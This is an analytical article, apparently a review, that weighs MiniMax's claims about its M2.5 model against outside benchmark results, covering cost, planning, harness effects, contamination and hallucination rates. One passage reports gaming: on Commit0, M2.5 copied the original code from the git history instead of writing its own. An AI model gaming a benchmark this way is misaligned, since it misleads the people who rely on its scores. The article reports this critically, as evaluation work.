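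There is less independent evidence on run time. In *MiniMax*, Artificial Analysis calculates a model's time per task by dividing its output tokens by its output speed. This leaves out the time tools take to run, where parallel calls would help most. Artificial Analysis also reports that on simple requests, M2.5 took a median of 21.4 seconds to begin its answer, including reasoning time, compared with a median of 18.3 seconds for open-weight models of similar size. These figures depend on the companies serving the model, but they provide no evidence that M2.5 reasons unusually quickly.

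The OpenHands Index, a set of software benchmarks, times whole tasks. In spring 2026, Michelini and Neubig reported in *The OpenHands Index* that Claude and GPT models resolved issues fastest, which they credited to parallel tool calls and efficient serving. Their comparison covered newer models than MiniMax's did, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so it neither confirms nor contradicts MiniMax's result for Opus 4.6.

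### The price of an hour and of a task

MiniMax writes that running M2.5 continuously for an hour at 100 tokens per second costs $1. The model would write 360,000 tokens in that time, which would cost $0.86 at the release price of $2.40 per million. The remaining $0.14 pays for about 450,000 tokens of new input at $0.30 per million.

An agent reads much more than that. At the rate MiniMax measured on SWE-bench Verified, M2.5 would process about 9.3 million tokens in an hour, nearly all input. Without caching, that could cost up to about $3.50. Providers charge less for cached text, and Artificial Analysis' average price for M2.5 implies about $0.04 per million cached tokens. If 90.4% of the tokens came from the cache, as on SWE-rebench, the hour would cost at most about $1.40. MiniMax's estimate of $1 is reasonable for a model that mostly writes, but low for a coding agent that writes at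 full speed.

Caching can affect cost more than the listed price does. When SWE-rebench turned on caching for another model, Claude Sonnet 4, the average cost per problem fell from $5.29 to $0.91.

MiniMax says that running M2.5 at 50 tokens per second costs $0.30 an hour, and that four copies could run for a year for $10,000. At that hourly price, four copies would cost $10,512 for their combined 35,040 hours. Output alone would cost about $7,600. However, Artificial Analysis lists M2.5's input price as $0.30 per million tokens, twice the release post's price for the slower version, which would noticeably raise the cost of an agent that mainly reads.

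MiniMax also writes that M2.5's output price is a tenth to a twentieth that of Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. This is true for Opus 4.6, which costs $25 per million output tokens, but not for GPT-5-Codex, the coding version of GPT-5. SWE-rebench lists GPT-5-Codex at $10, about four to eight times M2.5's price.

The cost of a whole task is a better guide, and on this measure the outside results roughly agree with MiniMax. On SWE-rebench's February problems, M2.5 cost $0.13 per problem and Opus 4.6 cost $1.12, about 8.6 times as much. But Opus solved 65.3% of them and M2.5 solved 54.6%. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $0.24 per solved problem for M2.5 and $1.72 for Opus, about seven times as much. OpenHands, which had early access to M2.5, put its price at about a thirteenth of Opus's.

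M2.5 was cheap because its price per token was low. Input tokens for its faster version cost a seventeenth as much as Opus's, but M2.5 used 1.8 times as many tokens as Opus on SWE-rebench, which offset part of the savings. Other open-weight models were also cheap. Kimi K2.5 cost $0.21 per problem and solved 58.5%, while Step-3.5-Flash cost $0.14 and solved 59.6%.

### M2.5 beside later models

M2.5 is no longer competitive with the best models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis has marked it as deprecated and tests it less often than current models. In February, OpenHands ranked it fourth on its index, ahead of Claude Sonnet. By June, it had dropped out of the top 15, according to a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face. Newer models explain only part of the drop, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still on the list. OpenHands had found the git-history shortcut in the meantime, so M2.5's own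 score had probably fallen too.

M2.5 has also lost its price advantage. By August, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, less than a quarter of M2.5's output price. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Artificial Analysis ranked V4 Flash above MiniMax's M3, a successor to M2.5, at about a tenth of the cost per task. MiniMax has since cut its prices too. M3.1-Flash costs $0.10 per million tokens, averaged over a typical mix of cached text, new input and output, compared with $0.21 for M2.5.

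In March, M2.7 was on the Pareto frontier of score and cost in Artificial Analysis' tests, meaning no rival beat it on both. By mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol held most of the frontier in Artificial Analysis' comparison of score and cost per task.

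## What shows that M2.5 breaks tasks down better

MiniMax uses the term task decomposition for two skills. The first is planning a project's features, structure and interface before writing any code. The second is dividing work so that independent steps run at the same time, which reduces the time spent waiting for tools.

MiniMax has published no direct measure of either. It could have reported how many of M2.5's attempts begin with a specification, or how many tool requests the model makes per reply, alongside the same figures for M2.1. Those counts still wouldn't show that the plans were good, which would require comparing similar projects built with and without a specification. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it is scores on long tasks that seem to need planning.

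### Where the specifications came from

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* suggests that M2.5's habit of writing specifications came from instructions written by MiniMax's experts. To collect examples of application building, the experts wrote system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Some of these encouraged the model to write a specification before the code, keep a structured to-do list and test its own work. Others corrected bad habits of earlier models, such as overusing gradient backgrounds. MiniMax also writes that the habit "emerged during training", which suggests instead that the model discovered it by itself, perhaps because attempts that began with a plan earned higher rewards.

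MiniMax then removed parts of these instructions from the training data, a technique it calls prompt distillation. Suppose a user asks for a tennis court booking site, and the system prompt includes the line "Write a specification before you code". The model writes a specification covering courts, time slots and cancellations, makes a to-do list, then builds the site and tests it. The site passes inspection, so MiniMax keeps the attempt as a training example, but deletes the line about specifications from the prompt. The example now shows a model writing a specification without being told to.

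In symbols, let $x$ be the request, $p$ the full system prompt and $p'$ the shortened one. The model produces its replies $y$ with the full prompt, and training makes the same replies more probable with the shortened one:

$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p, x), \qquad \max_\theta \; \log \pi_\theta(y \mid p', x).$$

Because $p'$ omits the instruction, the model learns to write specifications by default. If $p'$ were the same as $p$, the model would mainly get better at following the instruction.

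MiniMax had already described using this technique to turn instructions into habits in M2.1 in its post of 22 January, three weeks before it released M2.5. That post doesn't name the habits the experts wanted to instil, so the instruction about specifications may have come later.

The habit therefore "emerged" only in a weak sense. It appeared during training, but MiniMax's experts had very probably asked for it first. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened it afterwards. If attempts with a specification passed more often, the updates would have made specifications more common, and the process reward for well-structured reasoning may have had the same effect. The completion-time reward slightly discourages the habit, since a specification of 1,500 tokens takes 15 seconds to write at 100 tokens per second. M2.5 may also have begun to write specifications for kinds of work that the experts'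 prompts never covered, which would fit the word "emerged" better.

MiniMax could settle much of this by counting the specifications the model writes after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. If specifications were already common after fine-tuning, the model learned the habit by imitation. MiniMax has published neither count.

### Reasoning kept between tool calls

A plan helps only as long as the model can still see it. The M2 models use what MiniMax calls interleaved thinking: they reason before each tool request, and the harness keeps that reasoning in the context for later turns. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* treats an attempt as a sequence of turns,

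$$\tau = (r_t, a_t, o_t)_{t=1}^{T},$$

where $r_t$ is the reasoning at turn $t$, $a_t$ is the action that follows it (here without the reasoning) and $o_t$ is the tool's result. A model that did all its reasoning at the start couldn't revise its plan when a test failed. A model that reasoned at every turn but lost its earlier reasoning could respond to the failure, but might not remember why it had made the change.

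Suppose an agent is repairing add_months in the calendar library. At turn 2, it finds that add_years relies on add_months and plans to check add_years after the repair. At turn 3, it edits add_months. If the harness has deleted the earlier reasoning, the context at turn 4 contains the edit and its result but not the plan to check add_years. Unless the model finds the connection again, it finishes without checking add_years.

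MiniMax tested the effect of keeping the reasoning from earlier turns by deleting it before each request. The technical report describes consistent gains from keeping it, particularly large in deep search and software engineering, but gives no numbers. MiniMax (2025) had published figures for the original M2 in a post on 3 November.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
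|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 87 | 64 | +23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | +12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | +7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | +6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | +2.2 |

The gain on SWE-bench Verified is the smallest of the five, about 11 problems out of 500. That's hard to reconcile with the report's remark about software engineering, unless the later experiment used a different model or harder tasks. The largest gain is on τ²-Bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking with a customer.

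These figures show that M2 relied on its earlier reasoning, but not how much better it plans than a model trained to work without that reasoning. MiniMax's supervised fine-tuning used examples with interleaved thinking, so part of the drop in scores may come from giving the model context in a form it wasn't trained on. M2 also already used interleaved thinking, so that alone can't explain why M2.5 would plan better than M2.1.

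MiniMax found that many applications dropped M2's reasoning between turns, partly because a widely used OpenAI interface gave them no way to send it back to the model. M2.5 may well plan worse in applications that do this than it did in MiniMax's tests.

### Tool requests made in parallel

To call tools in parallel, a model has to identify which steps don't depend on each other. For example, it can open five files at once, but it has to make a fix before testing it.

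MiniMax credits parallel calls with helping to cut M2.5's time per task, and the completion-time reward encourages the model to make them. But MiniMax hasn't published how often M2.1 or M2.5 makes parallel calls. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) says that OpenHands publishes full records of its tests, including every model reply, tool call and timing. OpenHands has tested both models, so anyone could estimate how often each makes parallel calls by dividing its number of tool calls by its number of replies, but nobody appears to have done so.

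### Three benchmarks of long tasks

MiniMax reports scores on three benchmarks in which an agent builds something large. A model that plans badly should score poorly on these benchmarks, although they don't measure planning separately.

VIBE-Pro is MiniMax's own benchmark for building complete applications and a harder version of its earlier VIBE. MiniMax's *Why We Built VIBE Bench* (2026) lists five kinds of project in the original VIBE: websites, scientific simulations, Android apps, iOS apps and server software. An agent tries out each finished application and grades its execution, interaction and appearance.

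MiniMax also built HyperTask, in which each task has about 100 separate requirements. It scores the results against criteria that experts wrote.

In NL2Repo, the agent must turn a written description into a whole software library. MiniMax calls this benchmark internal, but *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), from ByteDance and several other institutions, describes a public one with the same purpose and nearly the same name. MiniMax most likely used it or a version of it. The public benchmark has 104 Python libraries. For each one, the agent gets an empty folder and a document averaging 18,800 tokens. The score is the average share of the original library's tests that the new code passes.

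| Benchmark | M2.5 | M2.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | M2.5's gap to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBE-Pro | 54.2 | 55.6 | 41.0 | 55.6 | 1.4 |
| HyperTask | 59.4 | 67.6 | 50.9 | 75.7 | 16.3 |
| NL2Repo | 26.6 | 39.8 | 35.9 | 43.7 | 17.1 |

If M2.5 broke tasks down about as well as Opus, it should also come close to Opus on HyperTask and NL2Repo, where there is so much to break down. It probably comes close on VIBE-Pro in large part because it was trained on similar tasks. MiniMax chose its training examples for application building with the same kind of inspection, and the experts asked for specifications for these tasks in particular. Some strong models also score about the same on VIBE-Pro. M2.7 scored only 1.4 points higher than M2.5 there, compared with 8.2 points higher on HyperTask and 13.2 on NL2Repo.

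However, the low NL2Repo score only partly reflects planning "like an architect". In the public version, the document already gives the expected folder structure and describes the functions and classes that the tests use, so much of the design is done. The model still has to choose the order of the work and keep many files consistent with each other, often over more than a hundred turns.

*NL2Repo-Bench* examines planning more directly, although it didn't test M2.5. The harness included a to-do list tool, and models that used it more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.711. Part of this correlation comes from Qwen3-Thinking, which never used the tool and scored lowest. Without that model, the published counts give a correlation of about 0.63. GPT-5 devoted a larger share of its tool calls to the list than any other model but passed only 21.7% of the tests, because it often stopped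 to wait for a user's confirmation.

Practice on similar tasks may matter more. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model on a stronger model's attempts to build whole projects, drawn from 5,577 environments. The Qwen model's score rose from 23.8 to 46.4 on NL2Repo, but by only 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. Its new NL2Repo score was higher than the 42.1 scored by MiniMax's much larger M3, but lower than the 75.3 scored by Claude Opus 5, the best model listed.

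M2.5 may therefore have scored 26.6 mainly because it had little practice at building whole libraries, which fits with MiniMax crediting new data of this kind for M2.7's gain. That explanation would weaken the claim that M2.5 breaks tasks down better, because if training had taught it a general skill at breaking down software projects, more of that skill should have carried over to a kind of project it had rarely practised.

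None of these scores shows progress over M2.1 either, because the technical report gives results only for M2.5 and M2.7.

### Outside tests of building software

The first outside result, which seemed to support MiniMax, depended heavily on M2.5's access to the original code. On the day of the release, OpenHands singled out M2.5's results on long tasks that involve building new applications. It based this on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite the missing code of real libraries. Eight days later, Neubig reported that M2.5 had taken the git-history shortcut on this benchmark, copying the original code instead of writing its own. With the history removed, M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and M2.1's fell from 25.0% to 12.5%.

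M2.5 was still ahead, but barely. All the scores Neubig lists are multiples of 6.25%, apart from rounding, which suggests a set of 16 libraries. If so, M2.5 completed three and M2.1 two. The difference in time was larger, with M2.5 taking 1,404 seconds and M2.1 taking 2,947. M2.5's greater speed could come from better planning or parallel calls, but also from faster servers.

M2.5 did poorly in a larger test. In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026), most of them at the evaluation company Vals AI, asked 16 models to build 50 web applications from written specifications, with up to five hours for each. An agent then used each finished application in a browser, following set workflows such as creating an account and publishing a post. A workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded.

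| Applications | M2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (23) | 29.4% | 73.2% |
| Medium (19) | 3.5% | 54.1% |
| Hard (8) | 0% | 20.9% |
| All (50) | 14.9% | 57.6% |

Tran and colleagues point out that M2.5 and Opus were only 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench. Here they were 42.7 points apart, and M2.5 almost never succeeded on the harder applications. It also took 51.1 minutes per application, compared with 21.3 for Opus, although MiniMax had found the two equally fast on SWE-bench Verified.

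Part of the contrast with VIBE-Pro may come from the scoring. Suppose a workflow has ten steps, and a model must get at least nine right to pass. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass 91% of workflows. At 75% per step, it will pass only 24%. A difference of 20 points per step becomes 67 points per workflow. If VIBE-Pro gives credit for each criterion separately, as MiniMax's training inspection does, it would show a much smaller gap between the same two models.

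M2.5 was also at somewhat of a disadvantage because it could test its work in a browser but couldn't see the pages as images, while most of the other models could. This probably explains only a little of the gap. When Tran and colleagues switched off vision for GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a version of Opus 4.6, all three still did better than the open-weight models. The comparison used only one harness and one set of web technologies, so M2.5 might do better with others.

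M2.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 13.2 points on VIBE-Pro and 8.5 on HyperTask, both of which MiniMax designed. But Gemini passed 32.0% of the workflows on *Vibe Code Bench*, more than twice M2.5's share, and was also well ahead on NL2Repo. M2.5's advantage in building software therefore seems to depend on tasks or grading similar to those MiniMax trained it on.

Tran and colleagues found that, across all models, 46.7% of failed workflows in applications that started properly failed because a requested feature was missing. A specification and a to-do list ought to prevent this kind of mistake. They also found that models that used the browser more during development scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72, so the experts' instruction to test one's own work was probably sound. Tran and colleagues don't report how often M2.5 wrote a plan or tested its work, but they have published the full record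 of each model's attempts. Anyone can check whether M2.5 wrote a plan before coding, and whether that plan included the features it left out.

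## Benchmark scores from MiniMax and from outside testers

M2.5 scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but far lower in outside tests of building whole applications. M2.5 has four published SWE-bench Verified scores, each from a different harness.

| Harness | Instructions to the model | Run by | Runs | M2.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | replaced by MiniMax | MiniMax | 4 | 80.2% |
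| Droid | default | MiniMax | not stated | 79.7% |
| OpenCode | default | MiniMax | not stated | 76.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | the same for every model | SWE-bench's maintainers | not stated | 75.8% |

MiniMax must have averaged several runs in Droid and OpenCode too, because no whole number of solved problems out of 500 gives 79.7% or 76.1%. The 75.8% appears on M2.5's Hugging Face page and comes from a February run of current models. Willison (2026) welcomed that run in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because the laboratories had not reported the results themselves.

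### Why the harness changes the score

The highest and lowest of the four scores differ by 4.4 points, or 22 problems, which is probably too much to be luck. If M2.5's results differed at random on 60 problems between two harnesses, the gains and losses would mostly cancel, leaving a typical difference of about 8 problems.

mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, so to repair SymPy's kernS function the model has to find and edit the code with typed commands. Claude Code has separate tools for reading and editing files. Instructions matter as well. A model told to reproduce the bug first and rerun the tests afterwards will catch mistakes that it might otherwise miss. Because MiniMax replaced Claude Code's instructions, the 80.2% belongs to a combination of model, harness and instructions that an ordinary Claude Code user doesn't have.

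The headline score is therefore a poor guide to how M2.5 performs elsewhere, but comparisons within one harness are more informative. Opus 4.6 scored 78.9% in Droid, 75.9% in OpenCode and 75.6% in mini-SWE-agent. M2.5 solved four more problems than Opus 4.6 in Droid and one more in each of the others, leads too small to show that either model is better.

MiniMax presents the Droid and OpenCode results as evidence that M2.5 can work in unfamiliar harnesses, but the company probably trained M2.5 in OpenCode, or in a modified version it calls "our OpenCode Agent".

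M2.5 scored 3.6 points lower in OpenCode than in Droid. Opus dropped nearly as much, by 3.0 points, so OpenCode is probably just a less effective harness for these problems. If practice in OpenCode had given M2.5 a special advantage, its lead over Opus should have been larger in OpenCode than in Droid, but it was slightly smaller.

M2.5 performed about as well as Opus in three harnesses, one of them chosen and run by outsiders, so its skill at short Python repairs doesn't seem to depend on one set of tools. These results don't show whether training in hundreds of harnesses produced that flexibility, because Opus is just as flexible and nobody has published a comparison with a copy of M2.5 trained in a single harness. MiniMax also hasn't listed its training harnesses, so Droid and mini-SWE-agent may have been among them.

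### Terminal tasks

Changing the harness moves M2.5's score by a few points on SWE-bench Verified, but it can reverse the ranking of models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. One task is to use Yelp reviews to train a text classifier that stays under 150 megabytes and reaches an accuracy of 0.62 on hidden reviews. Wizwand's collection of published results, *Command-line Interface Tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0*, includes M2.5's predecessor in three harnesses.

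| Model | Terminus 2 | Claude Code | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.3 | 53.9 | 51.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7 | 41.6 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.4 | 9.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.2 | 30.9 | 25.8 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 32.6 | 42.7 | 39.3 |

M2.1 came last of these five in Terminus 2 and second in the other two. This version of Terminus 2 requires commands in the JSON data format, which a model that has mostly practised ordinary tool requests may handle badly. Kimi's score of 9 in Claude Code surely reflects some incompatibility, since the same model solved about half the tasks in Terminus 2.

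The effect isn't always so large. The official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists Claude 5 Fable at 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, each with a margin of about two points. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench scores for pairs of model and agent program because the program can change the score so much.

For the M2.5 release, MiniMax ran Terminal-Bench in Claude Code, where M2.1 had done relatively well. It also corrected the containers of some tasks, allowed two hours per task and retried any attempt that ended in an empty reply. For its later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the company switched to Terminus 2 with commands in XML. The report lists scores of 51.7% for M2.5 and 65.4% for Opus 4.6, with four trials per model, though some rivals' scores come from their developers' own reports.

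Vals AI also used Terminus 2 and counted one attempt per task. Its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists M2.5 at 41.6%, or 37 tasks, and Opus 4.6 at 58.4%, or 52 tasks. Both models scored lower than in MiniMax's table, M2.5 by 10 points and Opus by 7. MiniMax used a checked version of the tasks and may have set a more generous time limit, so the lower scores don't mean that MiniMax's figures are wrong. The gap between the models was roughly similar in both tests, at 13.7 points for MiniMax and 16.9 for Vals AI. M2.5 was clearly behind Opus at general command-line work, although it ties with Opus at repairing Python libraries.

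Opus 4.6 no longer represents the best models. In June, GPT-5.5 led the same Vals AI list with 73.2%, and Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark because scores had saturated. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which covers the revised version, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3% in October. The other models MiniMax compared against in February, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also have successors.

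### Faulty tests and remembered repairs

SWE-bench Verified has flaws that matter most for models scoring around 80%. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 of its 500 problems and found two main faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require a detail that a correct repair doesn't need, and in 18.8%, they check for something the description doesn't mention.

OpenAI gives an example of each. One task, from the Python code checker pylint, is to produce diagrams that show type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which isn't named in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. A SymPy task describes one missing root of an equation, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three separate issues, so a model that repairs only the described issue fails.

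The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it covered (59.4%). If no model could solve those fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. M2.5 solved 401 on average in MiniMax's runs, so it either solved about 96% of the sound problems or also passed some of the faulty ones. This ceiling is rough, because a model can guess a function's name and the audit covered only problems that OpenAI's o3 had failed at least some of the time. Still, there is little room left near the top, so models of quite different ability can end up with similar scores.

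A model can exceed the ceiling if its training data included the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the engineers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from Django 4.1, a later version of the software. MiniMax could have ruled out most of this kind of exposure for M2.5 by searching its training data for the 500 repairs, but it hasn't reported doing so.

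### Newer software problems

SWE-rebench avoids most of the contamination by using recent problems. It also runs all models in the same harness and compares the date of each problem with the model's release date, according to *SWE-rebench*, an introduction to the benchmark by the cloud company Nebius. M2.5 came out on 12 February, and the 57 problems in the February set date from that month, so their fixes are very unlikely to be in its training data. For some tasks, SWE-rebench now also supplies the names of functions that the tests call directly, which deals with the fault in the pylint example.

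The table compares these results with the February run of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent. Within each column, the models used the same harness.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 60.0% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 64.4% |
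| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8% | 60.9% |

(GPT-5.2 used high reasoning effort in the first test and medium in the second.) M2.5 shared first place among these models on the old problems and came seventh of eight on the new ones. It went from five points ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 to six points behind. All the scores may have fallen only because the new problems are harder, but that alone doesn't explain why M2.5's score fell so much more than those of most of its rivals.

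Contamination is one possible explanation. Another is that MiniMax's training tasks resemble those in SWE-bench Verified. They use the same two kinds of test, and many of the repairs are similar in size, so M2.5 may have become especially good at that format without having seen the answers. The harness could also contribute. SWE-rebench limits the context to 128,000 tokens, about two-thirds of M2.5's window, and its notes mention keeping a model's earlier reasoning in the context only for OpenAI's models. If the harness drops M2.5's reasoning, its score would be lower, but doing this to the original M2 lowered its SWE-bench Verified score by only 2.2 points.

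M2.5 trails Opus partly because it is less consistent. On SWE-rebench, M2.5 solved 36 of the 57 problems at least once in five attempts, and Opus solved 40. On an average attempt, M2.5 solved 31 and Opus 37. The gap would therefore be smaller for a user who could try several times and recognize the right repair than for one who relied on the first answer.

M2.5 may also have been unlucky in the selection of only 57 problems, which would have lowered its rank against every rival. SWE-rebench described M2.5 as competitive with the best open-weight models on the January problems. I would not treat seventh place as exact, but the February results make a tie with Opus hard to believe.

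MiniMax's own results on other software benchmarks look better. On SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax reports 55.4% for M2.5 and 57.3% for Opus 4.6, averaged over four trials in Claude Code with MiniMax's own instructions. OpenAI's probes found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but it was rarer than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair. On two benchmarks covering several programming languages, MiniMax's results put M2.5 a point ahead of Opus on Multi-SWE-bench and 3.7 points behind on SWE-bench Multilingual. These scores suggest that M2.5 was close to Opus on more than one set of repairs, at least in MiniMax's set-up. An outside run of SWE-bench Pro in a common harness would show how much of that depends on the set-up.

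### Web search

MiniMax reports that M2.5 scores 76.3% on BrowseComp "with context management". The condition matters because clearing the history at 30% of the context window lets the model start over several times.

Suppose a model finds the answer in 30% of fresh starts and otherwise searches until the harness clears its history. If the starts were independent, four of them would give it a

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$$

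chance of finding the answer. Real starts are less independent, because a question that defeats the model once will often defeat it again. But the example shows why a score with this rule isn't comparable with one from a single long attempt. MiniMax hasn't published how often M2.5 started again.

The technical report compares M2.5 with other models on three search benchmarks, all in the *WebExplorer* harness.

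| Benchmark | M2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | M2.5's gap to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 76.3 | 74.7 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 7.7 |
| Wide Search | 70.3 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 9.1 |
| RISE | 50.2 | 58.8 | 63.3 | 68.5 | 18.3 |

Relative to the other models, M2.5 did best on BrowseComp, the benchmark whose style MiniMax had copied for its training questions. On RISE, which consists of real questions from human experts, M2.5 came last of the four, and its gap to Opus was more than twice as large as on BrowseComp. Some of its skill at BrowseComp may be specific to puzzles with obscured clues, or it may be weaker at operating a browser, which only RISE requires. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with MiniMax's statement that M2.5 "excels at expert-level search tasks". RISE is MiniMax's own benchmark, so bias against M2.5 is an unlikely explanation.

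### Office work

In the release post, MiniMax reports that M2.5 had an average win rate of 59.0% against "other mainstream models" on GDPval-MM, its internal test based on OpenAI's GDPval office tasks. Two models do the same task in MiniMax's harness, and a language model compares their complete trajectories and scores the result as a win, a tie or a loss.

An average win rate depends on the opponents. A model that wins 90% of its comparisons with a weak rival and 28% with a strong one also averages 59%. The rate depends too on the preferences of the judge, which assesses both the finished document and how professionally the agent worked. MiniMax may also have trained M2.5 on GDPval tasks.

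Artificial Analysis runs a separate test, GDPval-AA, on the same public tasks. Each model works in a common environment with a terminal and web access, and an automated judge compares the results in pairs. These comparisons give each model an Elo rating, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In its February results, Artificial Analysis rated M2.5 at 1,215, third among open-weight models behind GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

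MiniMax's technical report gives GDPval-AA scores of 35.0 for M2.5, 50.0 for M2.7 and 55.0 for Opus 4.6. These are evidently Elo ratings converted to a scale of 0 to 100. In March, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated M2.5 at 1,203 and M2.7 at 1,494. Subtracting 500 from each rating and dividing by 20 gives 35.2 and 49.7, close to the report's figures.

If that conversion is right, the 20-point gap between M2.5 and Opus is 400 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of wins for the weaker model, counting a tie as half a win, is

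$$\frac{1}{1+10^{400/400}} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%.$$

M2.5 would lose to Opus about ten times out of eleven. This doesn't strictly contradict the 59.0%, because the opponents, harness and judge were different. But a reader of the release post would hardly expect such a loss rate, and the outside test is the better guide to how M2.5's documents compare with those of the best models at the time.

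M2.5 also scored below Opus on MiniMax's other office tests. On Finance Modeling Pro, where models build financial models in Excel, M2.5 scored 33.8 and Opus 69.0. On a set of problems from the Microsoft Excel World Championship, M2.5 scored 49.8 and Opus 62.0. M2.5 was much further from the leading models in office work than in software repair, though the company's claim of "significant capability improvements" in office work may well be true.

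By June, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-5.5 at 1,769 and MiniMax's M3 at about 1,670, both above the roughly 1,600 that the conversion gives for Opus 4.6.

M2.5's Hugging Face page lists two more agent benchmarks. The model scored 6.2 on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of long assignments in banking, consulting and law, and 27.1 overall on WildClawBench, from the InternLM project. These low scores show that M2.5 failed most of the tasks in both tests. The page doesn't give the harness, the number of runs or results for other models, so it doesn't show whether M2.5's rivals did better.

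### Knowledge and reasoning

MiniMax's scores agree well with outside ones on questions that need no tools, where the choice of test harness matters much less. For these tests, MiniMax followed the methods of Artificial Analysis, which also ran its own tests of M2.5.

| Test | What it covers | MiniMax's score | Artificial Analysis' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 85.2 | 84.8 |
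| IFBench | following instructions | 70.0 | 71.6 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 69.5 | 66 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard questions in many subjects | 19.4 | 19.1 |

The largest difference is 3.5 points, and Artificial Analysis found a higher IFBench score than MiniMax did. This is decent evidence that MiniMax reports its measurements honestly, so the larger disagreements on agent tasks are more likely to come from differences in harnesses, time limits and the choice of problems than from invented numbers.

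The technical report gives M2.5 a score of 85.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. This looks like a mistake, because it is exactly M2.5's score on GPQA Diamond, and Hugging Face lists 80.1 for MMLU-Pro.

In MiniMax's own table, M2.5 scored lower than M2.1 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools (19.4, down from 22.2) and the same on IFBench (70.0). Training that emphasizes looking things up may do little for a test that doesn't allow it. M2.5's accuracy on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, rose from 22% to 25%, so the model hadn't simply forgotten facts.

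On AA-Omniscience, which lets models decline to answer, M2.5 declined much less often than M2.1. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it answered wrongly out of all those it didn't get right, was 88%, compared with 67% for M2.1. Out of 100 questions, M2.5 would answer about 25 correctly and 66 wrongly, and decline 9. M2.1 would answer about 22 correctly and 52 wrongly, and decline 26. Rewards that give nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal encourage guessing, but M2.1's training presumably included them too, so they don't explain the change by themselves. For someone using M2.5 to research an unfamiliar subject, 14 more wrong answers per hundred questions could easily outweigh three more correct ones.

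## What comparisons between successive models show

MiniMax released four versions of M2 in under five months, and most of the scores it reports rose over that period. The size and architecture stayed the same throughout, so a bigger network can't explain the gains. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax credits "the bulk of M2's real-world capability" to post-training, meaning supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. MiniMax makes a stronger claim in its first post on Forge, writing that training arbitrary agents at scale "enabled the breakthrough capabilities" of M2.5.

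The pre-trained network may have changed between releases. MiniMax describes a single round of pre-training but doesn't explicitly say that every release started from the same weights. Extra pre-training on code or web pages could raise scores without any change in post-training.

### Scores from M2 to M2.7

The technical report gives scores for M2.5 and M2.7, and for several benchmarks it also gives the total gain from M2 to M2.7. Subtracting that gain from M2.7's score gives M2's score.

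| Benchmark | M2 | M2.5 | M2.7 | M2 to M2.5 | M2.5 to M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 44.0 | 76.3 | 77.8 | +32.3 | +1.5 |
| Toolathlon (varied tools) | 18.8 | 38.3 | 46.3 | +19.5 | +8.0 |
| MLE Bench Lite (machine learning) | 40.0 | 51.5 | 66.6 | +11.5 | +15.1 |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 34.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 | +1.0 | +15.0 |
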